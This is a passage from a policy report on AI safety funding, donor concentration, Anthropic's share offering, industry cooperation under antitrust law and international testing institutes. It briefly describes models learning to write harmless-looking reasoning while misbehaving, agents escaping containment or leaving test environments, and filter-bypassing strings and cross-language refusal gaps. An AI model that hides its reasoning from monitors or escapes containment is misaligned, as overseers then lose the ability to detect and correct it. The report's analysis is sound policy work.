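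Manifund's list also includes five smaller funders. The eight funders listed as giving money in 2025 gave about $566 million in total, 72% of it from Coefficient. The concentration index used earlier for research groups is 0.54 for these funders, the same as if fewer than two funders of equal size had given all the money. For research staff, the index was equivalent to 31 groups of equal size. If every forecast for 2026 comes true, the funders' index will fall to 0.33, equivalent to three equal funders. These figures are rough because the totals include policy work and training programmes, and some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another.

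Governments provide further funding, though there doesn't seem to be a reliable total. Britain funds the UK AI Security Institute and research through ARIA, an agency that backs high-risk projects. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, run a programme called AI Forge. It offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year of work on subjects such as interpretability and control.

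### Too many donors and too few

Short grants make long projects risky. A project funded one year at a time, with an 80% chance of each renewal, has a 64% chance of lasting three years. Researchers who know this will prefer work they can finish in a year. They also spend time adapting the same idea to different funders' rules. AI Forge accepts only American universities, the data company Mercor's fund accepts institutions in the US or UK, and a recent call from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, required grantees to make all their work open source.

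Donors may also wait for each other. Suppose a shared tool costs $1 million, and each of n donors thinks that having it is worth $2 million, whoever pays. Each would pay if the others certainly wouldn't, but would rather let somebody else do it. If the donors can't talk, one stable outcome is that each pays with the same probability p, at which paying and waiting are equally attractive:

(1 − p)^(n−1) × $2 million = $1 million

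The left side is what a donor can expect to lose by waiting, and the right side is what the donor saves. The chance that nobody pays is then

(1 − p)^n = 0.5^(n/(n−1))

The chance that nobody pays for a tool all the donors want rises from 25% with two donors to 42% with five. Real donors do talk to each other, though, and can make conditional promises. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds much of SFF's giving, offered Lightcone Commons $10 million if other donors provided another $10 million. A donor who holds back after such an offer risks costing Lightcone Commons Tallinn's money as well.

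An unpopular idea has the opposite problem, because it needs only one donor who believes in it. If each donor independently has a 30% chance of backing it, its chance of being funded is 30% with one donor and 83% with five. In the example with two research approaches, a sole donor who wrongly thought B was hopeless could have left it with no researchers.

A field benefits from having many donors when ideas are controversial, and from donors who act together when everyone wants the same tool. AI safety funding seems better suited to the second case. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* cites a forum analysis that found that 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants Open Philanthropy recorded for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarking. Many researchers consider such tests important, and one year's list may be incomplete, but a field with several equally large donors would depend less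 on one donor's priorities.

The same donor can also spread its money widely. In 2025 it invited proposals in 21 research areas with a budget of about $40 million, according to Longterm Wiki. A large donor can also help by stating what it won't fund, so that others can step in. A commenter in the forum thread *lukeprog's quick takes* asked for such openness about right-of-centre policy work. The same reasoning applies to technical approaches that a dominant donor considers unpromising.

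### Open calls and quick grants

In an open call, a donor announces a subject and anyone eligible can apply. This helps donors find people they don't already know, but most applicants get nothing. In a 2026 round, a new initiative, grantmaking.ai, gave $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications, an average of about $30,000 per funded project. If each application took two working days, applicants spent about five person-years in total on applying.

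Open calls can be slow as well. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that selected 27 safety projects for about $10 million in 2025, closed two calls in May 2026 and promised decisions that summer. By November, Manifund could find no announcement of the winners. Applicants can't easily hire or commit to another project while waiting.

BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, awards small sums more quickly, deciding on its smallest grants in five days on average. It has made 1,276 grants of all sizes, averaging about $7,000. That's enough to pay for an experiment or a trip to meet a collaborator, but not to support a research group for long.

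Donors can also fund work quickly through regranting, in which they give trusted individuals a budget to spend as they choose. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a $143,000 grant that four people made in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research organisation. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which then won the $160 million grant from Coefficient. Manifund chose this example while raising money for the programme, so it shows regranting at its best rather than its usual results. Regrantors also tend to fund people they already know, which is fast but can make a close-knit field even more close-knit.

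### Directed programmes

A programme manager can make separate projects fit together, which an open call can't do. The manager picks a goal, works out which parts it requires, and pays a team to build each one.

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the clearest example in AI safety of funding that joins the work of separate teams. It was designed by David Dalrymple (davidad), whose list of basic alignment problems the 2025 review used. The plan is to describe part of the world in a mathematical model, write down which outcomes are unacceptable, and require an AI system to supply a proof that its actions will avoid them. Some teams work on languages for the models, others on machine learning that can produce proofs, and others on practical uses such as running an electricity grid. A team working alone would have little reason to build a proof tool, because the tool is of little use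 here without a model to apply it to.

The drawback is that all the teams depend on the manager's central idea. If nobody can describe the relevant part of the world accurately enough, a correct proof could still give false reassurance. However, the programme puts public money into an approach that few others pursue. It doesn't seem to have produced a safeguard that any frontier developer uses, though that would be a lot to expect from a programme that began in 2024.

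Coefficient directs research more loosely, by finding most of its grantees itself. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which lists organisations it would like people to start and offers them funding of $200,000 to more than $200 million. This could fill gaps in research that academics and companies have no reason to fill, though Coefficient decides what counts as a gap.

### Pooled funds

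In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money and use one selection process. Applicants then write one proposal instead of several, and no donor has to wait to find out what the others will do.

The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, started in July 2025 with £15 million and has since grown to over £27 million. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. In February 2026 the institute announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries, most of which have had too little time to produce results. The arrangement lets companies pay for outside research without choosing the researchers. But the amount each backer gave is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the fund depends on any one of them.

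The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, established the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with just over $10 million, about 1% of what Coefficient planned to give in 2026. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, managed the grants until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum then took over, so there was no longer an independent manager between the companies and the researchers they were paying. The fund distributed most of its money in 2024 and 2025, but it has announced no new grants since December 2025 and seems to be winding down.

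Lightcone Commons, which began in July 2026, pools money from individual donors and smaller funds. It imports applications from three other funding schemes, so applicants repeat less work. It charges donors a 5% fee, or less for large sums, to cover its own work and the evaluators'. It had expected to publish its first recommendations around 23 October but had published none by 1 November, although at least one organisation had announced its grant.

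Donors can pool money without agreeing on how to spend it. In 2026, SFF ran its first joint round for two donors, with $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz. The chief executive of the company that organises the rounds admitted that the process "created confusion and uncertainty", and that some projects evaluators recommended did not get through. SFF is also less of an alternative to Coefficient than it looks, because Moskovitz's fortune now supports both.

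### Prizes, computing power and single-purpose organisations

A prize lets a donor pay for a result without guessing who will achieve it. SFF has offered between $5 million and $20 million for getting frontier developers to inspect each other's security before deployment. This is a good subject for a prize because it is easier to recognise an inspection than to predict who could persuade rivals to hold one. But contestants have to cover their own costs until they win, which favours those with savings or an employer. SFF has tried to reduce this problem by also considering grants for people preparing inspections.

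Smaller prizes can reward existing work on neglected problems. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. It has paid $75,000 in prizes for earlier work and $132,000 in grants to eight of more than 100 applicants.

Compute grants give researchers processing time or hardware instead of money. They help academics who have good ideas but can't afford to train or run large models. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing power for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. It valued the pledge at $250 million over five years, but the computing may cost the company less than that to provide. The pledge doesn't cover salaries or access to companies' unreleased models, and it could draw researchers towards experiments that need a lot of Nvidia's chips.

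A focused research organisation (FRO) is a temporary nonprofit that works like a startup but aims to deliver one public tool or dataset. It suits projects that are too large for a doctoral student, unlikely to interest a journal and not profitable enough for a company. The Lean FRO, for example, was founded in 2023 to develop Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Lean already existed, but a paid team can fix bugs and write documentation, which academics get little credit for.

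Such an organisation commits its donors to one product for years. In 2024 a large public library of trained sparse autoencoders would have been an obvious project, because many teams wanted one. The later comparison with random baselines suggests that the organisation could have delivered the promised library without giving researchers a good way to find a model's concepts. This design works best when people already agree on what the tool has to do and can test whether it does.

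### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

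That figure fits the company's filings. The holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) cites media reports of a price of $83 a share. At that price, the holdings are worth $141 billion, and 80% of that is $113 billion.

The founders have promised this money but haven't spent it, and its value will change with the share price. It also isn't reserved for AI safety; KSL mentions hopes for donations to global health and animal welfare. KSL also reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* warns that the company's valuation could collapse or that employees could keep the money.

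Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund inside the company. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported that the plan needed stockholders' approval and that Anthropic had given few details of what the fund would support, offering only AI's effect on jobs as an example. The company's existing gifts aren't mainly for technical research either. It has given $40 million to Public First Action, which educates the public about AI policy (Anthropic, 2026). TNW lists another $200 million committed jointly with the Gates Foundation and $150 million for placing fellows in nonprofits.

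If the founders gave 1% of their pledge to AI safety each year, that would be $1.1 billion, more than Coefficient planned to give in 2026. That much money might be hard to spend well. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that new AI wealth will reach only a handful of policy groups with similar tactics, because donors will find few others ready to take the money. Technical research has more organisations, but most are too small to spend tens of millions of dollars quickly.

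The expected windfall may already affect other donors. Transformer discusses a donor named Kaufman, who reasoned that a dollar is worth more now if much more money will arrive next year. Someone else could decide not to give at all because Anthropic's founders will pay, which would repeat the waiting problem, with one very rich donor expected to step in.

### Whether Anthropic is the field's "sole funder"

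The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, thinks this money is already a problem. *AISN #86*, an issue of its newsletter, claims that Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety ecosystem and are "roughly its sole funder". It argues that researchers therefore avoid criticising the company for fear of losing grants or jobs, and that the share offering could make this worse.

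The Center is a party to this dispute. The day before the shares began trading, it published the "MisAnthropic" statement, calling on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power". Hendrycks has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. Both facts are reasons to check the claim against other evidence, though neither makes it wrong.

The claim doesn't fit the grant data if taken literally. None of the 13 funders in Manifund's table is known to get most of its money from Anthropic's leaders. Coefficient gave 72% of the 2025 total, and its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Individual research groups often have several backers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, a January 2026 announcement, lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the group's main supporters.

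Much of the field's money comes from people with financial or personal ties to Anthropic, even though the company's leaders aren't the ones giving it. Moskovitz and Tallinn, who fund Coefficient and SFF respectively, were both early investors in Anthropic, and the two funders together gave 78% of the 2025 total. Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. TNW similarly argues that, across the sector, new donations from founders, employees or company budgets all depend on the same few AI companies.

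It is harder to tell whether these ties keep people quiet. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a concern about what happens when a company's workforce becomes the main source of money for the groups meant to oversee it. The concern is reasonable, because a group can realise that a donor might object without being explicitly threatened. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommended grant over the recipient's public statements, which it called disturbing and contrary to its values. Other applicants will have noticed that what they say in public can cost them money, though this isn't evidence that donors protect Anthropic.

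The Center's evidence is that safety organisations have criticised Anthropic relatively little. They may also have held back because they think Anthropic behaves better than its rivals, an explanation the Center partly accepts. Some people do criticise Anthropic openly, and the MisAnthropic statement now has more than 1,000 signatories. In the autumn Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate, published a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought conflicted with its mission. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei answered at length, pointing to decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying a model called Mythos.

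These examples show that criticism is possible, but a list of critics leaves out people who stay silent. A better test would compare how organisations with different donors responded to the same event, such as Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. If groups with funding linked to Anthropic were much quieter than similar groups without it, the Center's explanation would look stronger.

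Anthropic didn't immediately answer The National's request for comment on the statement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the company had declined in October to discuss its prospectus with a columnist, citing legal limits on what companies can say before a share offering.

Some funders have tried to protect their independence. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient now donates its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants can't raise the value of its own holdings. Research groups can also look for donors outside the usual network, as METR did. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, but that METR can test unreleased models only because companies let it. A group that depends on Anthropic for access may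 hesitate to criticise it even if all its money comes from elsewhere.

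## Cooperation between companies and the limits set by antitrust law

Frontier developers could also reduce fragmentation by sharing what they learn with each other. Sharing a result takes much less work than rediscovering it. But the developers compete for the same customers, and US antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on.

### Why rivals share too little

Each company would rather let a rival pay for the research, just as donors wait for each other to pay for a shared tool. A company may also withhold a result it already has.

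Suppose one of five companies finds a fix for a safety problem that would be worth $4 million to each of the others. Explaining it to them would take $1 million of staff time and reveal training details whose secrecy is worth $3 million to the company. Sharing would also make an industry-wide scandal less likely, which is worth $1 million to the company. The four rivals would gain $16 million in total, but the company would have a net loss of $3 million, so it doesn't share the fix.

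A regular exchange can make sharing worthwhile for each company. If each finds one such fix a year and they all share, each loses $3 million on its own fix and gains $16 million from the others'. But a company that takes the others' results and withholds its own gains the $16 million without losing the $3 million, and its rivals can't easily tell that it had anything to share.

These invented figures leave out some private benefits of openness. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that responsible practices help a company recruit, and that rivals copy a practice when candidates give it as their reason for going elsewhere. This may be true of practices that candidates can see, but privately warning a rival about a flaw in a test environment does not help a company recruit.

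### Five forms of cooperation

The companies have tried or planned several kinds of cooperation, listed here roughly in order of how much they commit members to.

| Arrangement | Members | What it involves | Enforcement | Results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper on readable reasoning (July 2025) | Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere | Recommendations | None | A shared research agenda |
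| Frontier Model Forum (since 2023) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | Sharing information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | No public penalties | Public reports; private exchanges that outsiders can't assess |
| Talks that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Joint work on safety and standards | None | A plan for a standards body |
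| White House Accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Not legally enforceable | Some agreements with outside evaluators |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as founders | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Not yet specified | Not launched |

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, warns that this may not last. If training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, a model may learn to write such reasoning and misbehave anyway. Companies could also switch to designs that do most of their reasoning in hidden states, leaving little text to read.

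"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that developers measure how well monitors can read a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and deploy the model. It sets no level of readability at which a company should stop, and nobody checks whether companies follow the advice. The lack of a threshold and of enforcement probably made it easier for employees of rival companies to agree on the recommendations. It also means that a company that finds a cheaper design with unreadable reasoning has a commercial reason to use it and no obligation not to. When OpenAI reported in 2026 that its models' written reasoning had become less readable, nobody had the power under the paper's recommendations to demand a change.

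### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum in July 2026, though that count leaves out Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. The Forum set up the AI Safety Fund and publishes reports on testing and safety practices.

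In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. Regular exchange of this kind could make it worthwhile for a company to share what it finds. Outsiders can't tell how well the agreement works, because they don't know what the companies have told each other or kept back.

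The containment failures of 2026 are a reason to doubt that information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum works, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all members. But a company can't warn the others about an escape it hasn't noticed.

### The September talks and the White House Accord

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he compared this to airlines helping each other with safety. Neither other company responded to requests for comment, so this account comes only from OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* adds that the talks appeared to be about safety measures rather than a broader agreement to slow development. OpenAI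 confirmed the same day that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Two weeks later President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its main provisions as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but signatories face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

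OpenAI presents its November agreements with outside evaluators as part of its commitments under the Accord. But Altman had promised to bring in such evaluators more than two weeks before the signing, so it's unclear how much the Accord changed. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, describes the situation eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

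Companies have since signed or helped write further pledges. In November ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, joined six governments in a "Paris call for AI safety and security". They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed and that it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises.

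On 4 December King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles, which executives from several AI companies helped to write. One principle is that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the guidelines aren't meant to shape future regulation. Such pledges may make misconduct more embarrassing, but they are so general that an outsider would struggle to show a company had broken one.

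### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The planned Standards Authority grew out of a proposal that Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked well, passing them could become a condition of deploying a frontier model in the United States. According to TechCentral, most of the board would be independent of the AI industry.

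By September the plan no longer included government oversight. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to start the body on their own by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on unnamed sources. The White House had drafted an executive order for a joint body with the industry. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed more regulation, 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of The Information's report. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

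The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing promises, and certify auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should also run tests, which a centre in the US Commerce Department already does. The group was considering Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as a scientific adviser, but hadn't yet approached all its candidates. If she took the role, the Authority would need to keep her out of decisions about certifying METR.

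Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has said what the Authority could do to a company that breaks its rules. FINRA gets its power from the law, which requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to it, so a broker that FINRA expels can lose its business. An AI developer that disliked the Authority's findings could presumably leave.

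The companies had not launched the Authority by 4 December, as far as public reports show. If they do, its rules on incidents could help researchers more than its tests would. Some containment failures took three to four months to become public, and a fixed reporting deadline could shorten that. But the benefit would depend on who received the reports. If only the Authority's staff could read them, a rival wouldn't learn which test environment to check.

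### Warnings and release dates

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Suppose Company A discovers that a short string of text switches off its model's filters, and that the same string works on Company B's model. A sends B the string and a description of its fix. B repairs its model, and the two go on competing as before.

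In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, issued a policy statement on a similar kind of exchange, the sharing of information about cybersecurity threats. They concluded that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the statement covers technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. It doesn't offer the same assurance to companies that share prices, costs, customer information or strategic plans.

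Suppose companies A and B could both release a new model in March but agree to wait until June. Customers wait three months for a better product, and neither company risks losing them to the other. The delay might give both companies time to fix a dangerous flaw. But two companies with safe models could want the same agreement to avoid the expense of racing. A court would have to work out which kind of agreement it was dealing with. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see such a deal as restricting output or slowing innovation.

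A safety motive may not be enough to protect an agreement between companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raises the possibility that antitrust law could prevent a coordinated pause in AI development.

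A company can still slow down without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan, but it had no assurance that rivals would wait.

Many safety agreements go further than sharing warnings but don't set release dates. If developers promise not to release any model that fails a common test more than 1% of the time, the promise will still affect when each model comes out. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company which helps set a safety threshold also influences when a rival's model can pass it. This could become a problem for the Standards Authority if passing its tests became a condition of release.

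### Withdrawn guidelines and a proposed exemption

In December 2024, near the end of the Biden administration, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under the guidelines, the agencies would normally not challenge a joint project that met the conditions for a "safety zone". On 23 February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry, which the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, welcomed in a comment. By July the agencies had issued no replacement, according to aicentral, and in September the Justice Department was reportedly still considering new guidance.

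Some proposed safe harbours would be of little use to AI safety researchers. In *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the Washington think tank ITIF asks the agencies to restore a 1996 safety zone for exchanging information in health care. The zone covered price and wage surveys run by a third party, using data more than three months old. Each statistic had to come from at least five providers, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. A warning about a flaw in a model can't wait three months, and it may be useful precisely because it comes from one company. ITIF wants the zone only as a starting point and also asks for broader protection for data that are old, anonymous or combined from several companies. Researchers could use such data to study, for example, how often agents leave their test environments.

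Another proposal reported by aicentral would protect joint research by companies with less than 25% of a market. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together would probably exceed that share. A suggestion on Lawfare, a legal website, fits them better. It would have the antitrust agencies announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason instead of treating it as automatically illegal.

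It isn't clear how much legal uncertainty has reduced safety research. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. But after the agencies withdrew the guidelines, the Forum's members signed their agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Commercial secrecy seems to better explain why companies withhold technical findings. The law is a more serious obstacle to an agreement about the pace of AI development.

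A bill by Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Adam Schiff would give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption to share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reports that the bill had become part of the annual defence bill. It doesn't seem to have become law by early December. As reported, the bill would protect Company A's warning to Company B if the warning concerned one of these threats, but not their agreement to wait until June.

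### Amodei's request for a waiver

Amodei asked for more than this in September, when he wanted a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for one. They may not disagree about the law, because Lehane was talking about the companies' current safety work, while Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), was discussing measures that include limits on progress. Amodei said that some of these measures would be "legally challenging" without government support.

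Current and former antitrust officials were sceptical, as Mondaq reports:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.
- Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before him, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products and make no exception for AI.
- Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing rules leave room for safety work. He mentioned the 2014 statement and offered a meeting to any developer with a concern.
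- Jonathan Kanter, who used to lead that division, said companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that legitimate safety collaboration is already legal.

These answers give companies more reassurance about sharing a vulnerability than about agreeing to slow down. Companies could get more certainty by asking the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. But agency guidance doesn't bind the courts, and a state or private company could still sue. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection, including lower damages if they notify the government, but Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial. Because the act is meant for joint research, it would also be strange to rely on it to protect an agreement to do less research.

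If Congress set the limits, companies could follow them without making an agreement with each other. A law would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate, which an antitrust waiver wouldn't do. Ya Libnan reports that on 30 November Amodei outlined legislation that would, among other things, make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The same day Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass humans, with developers proving their safeguards before each new threshold.

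### Whether standards protect the public or incumbents

Ferguson's remark reflects a common objection that large companies favour safety rules because their smaller competitors can't afford them. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture" and argues that only big developers can afford its fixed costs.

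If a yearly audit cost $20 million, it would take 0.04% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion a year and 20% at one that earns $100 million. Outside evaluation can cost far more. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. No law seems likely to require a contract of that size, but if customers came to expect one, few startups could compete.

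Some critics object mainly to who would write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he questions whether the industry should police itself, and says Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that the Standards Authority would leave developers of open-weight models with little say over standards.

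Restricting access to a model can likewise improve security while putting some companies at a disadvantage. Members of Project Glasswing, a consortium Anthropic created to find security flaws in critical infrastructure, got exclusive access to a model called Mythos Preview. This makes it harder for criminals to use the model for hacking, but it gives members an advantage over competitors who can't use it.

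Supporters of common standards can reply that the rules needn't apply to small companies. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework that covers only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. For a company at the revenue threshold, a $20 million audit would cost 4% of that revenue. Hassabis would also exempt startups and academic systems. Passing a respected test could even help newcomers by giving customers who had never heard of them some reason to trust their models.

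Anthropic's draft bill would also make it hard to block a harmless competitor. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable danger of soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill is an early draft by a company with an interest in the outcome, and Congress could change any part of it.

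These exemptions address much of the objection about cost, but they leave some dangerous models uncovered. A small company can release a downloadable model, others can then remove its safeguards, and the resulting harm doesn't depend on the company's revenue. The research threshold could also require a neolab with no product to comply because it spends over $1 billion a year on research, even though critics want to protect newcomers of this kind.

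A standard can both protect the public and shield incumbents from competition, so it makes sense to judge each requirement separately. Requiring companies to report containment failures seems easy to defend, because a small developer can file a report at little expense and other developers can learn from it. A compulsory waiting period or pass mark needs stronger evidence, since it keeps products off the market. The companies that would benefit from such a requirement still hold much of that evidence.

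## Public institutes, shared facilities and a joint laboratory

Governments don't have to wait for companies to share that evidence. They can link their own testing institutes, pay for shared research equipment, or build a joint laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The existing network of institutes centralises testing methods, and a shared facility centralises expensive equipment. A joint laboratory would also put many of the researchers under one management.

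### A network of national institutes

Government AI safety institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China isn't a member. In the network's mission statement (2024), members promised to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions.

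By July 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had run three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first in 2024. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, which examined whether a model's results change with the language of the test and how AI graders compare with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). Most safety benchmarks exist only in English, so they would miss a model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Malay. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), examines nine languages in detail, including Cantonese and Telugu.

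The third test was on agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another on hacking. One of the test's most useful results, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), was that the automated judges used for grading were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time in every language, and an automated judge detects 90% of them in English but only 50% in Kiswahili. The model would appear to fail 9% of the time in English and 5% in Kiswahili, so it would look safer in Kiswahili only because the judge missed more harmful answers. Few institutes employ speakers of all these languages, so a single institute would have struggled to discover this grading problem.

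The members did not share the work evenly, though. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* finds that the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools in every joint test. Australia also ran independent tests in the two later ones, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests or variations in the joint test on agents. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought regional risks into the test, but its institute was the only one of the four non-lead institutes contributing substantially to the design that didn't run any models. An institute in this position can shape the questions but gets little practice in running a test on its own. Neither of the later reports lists the United States among the participants.

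In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, having just finished their first joint guidance on good practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how to choose benchmarks, keep model settings and scoring rules comparable, get a model to show what it can do, and log the results. This should help with cases like that of the two teams that reported failure rates of 2% and 20% from similar answers. But the guidance came 20 months after the network's launch, and the members still have to agree on further guidance for agents, the systems that caused the serious incidents of 2026.

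### New names and voluntary access

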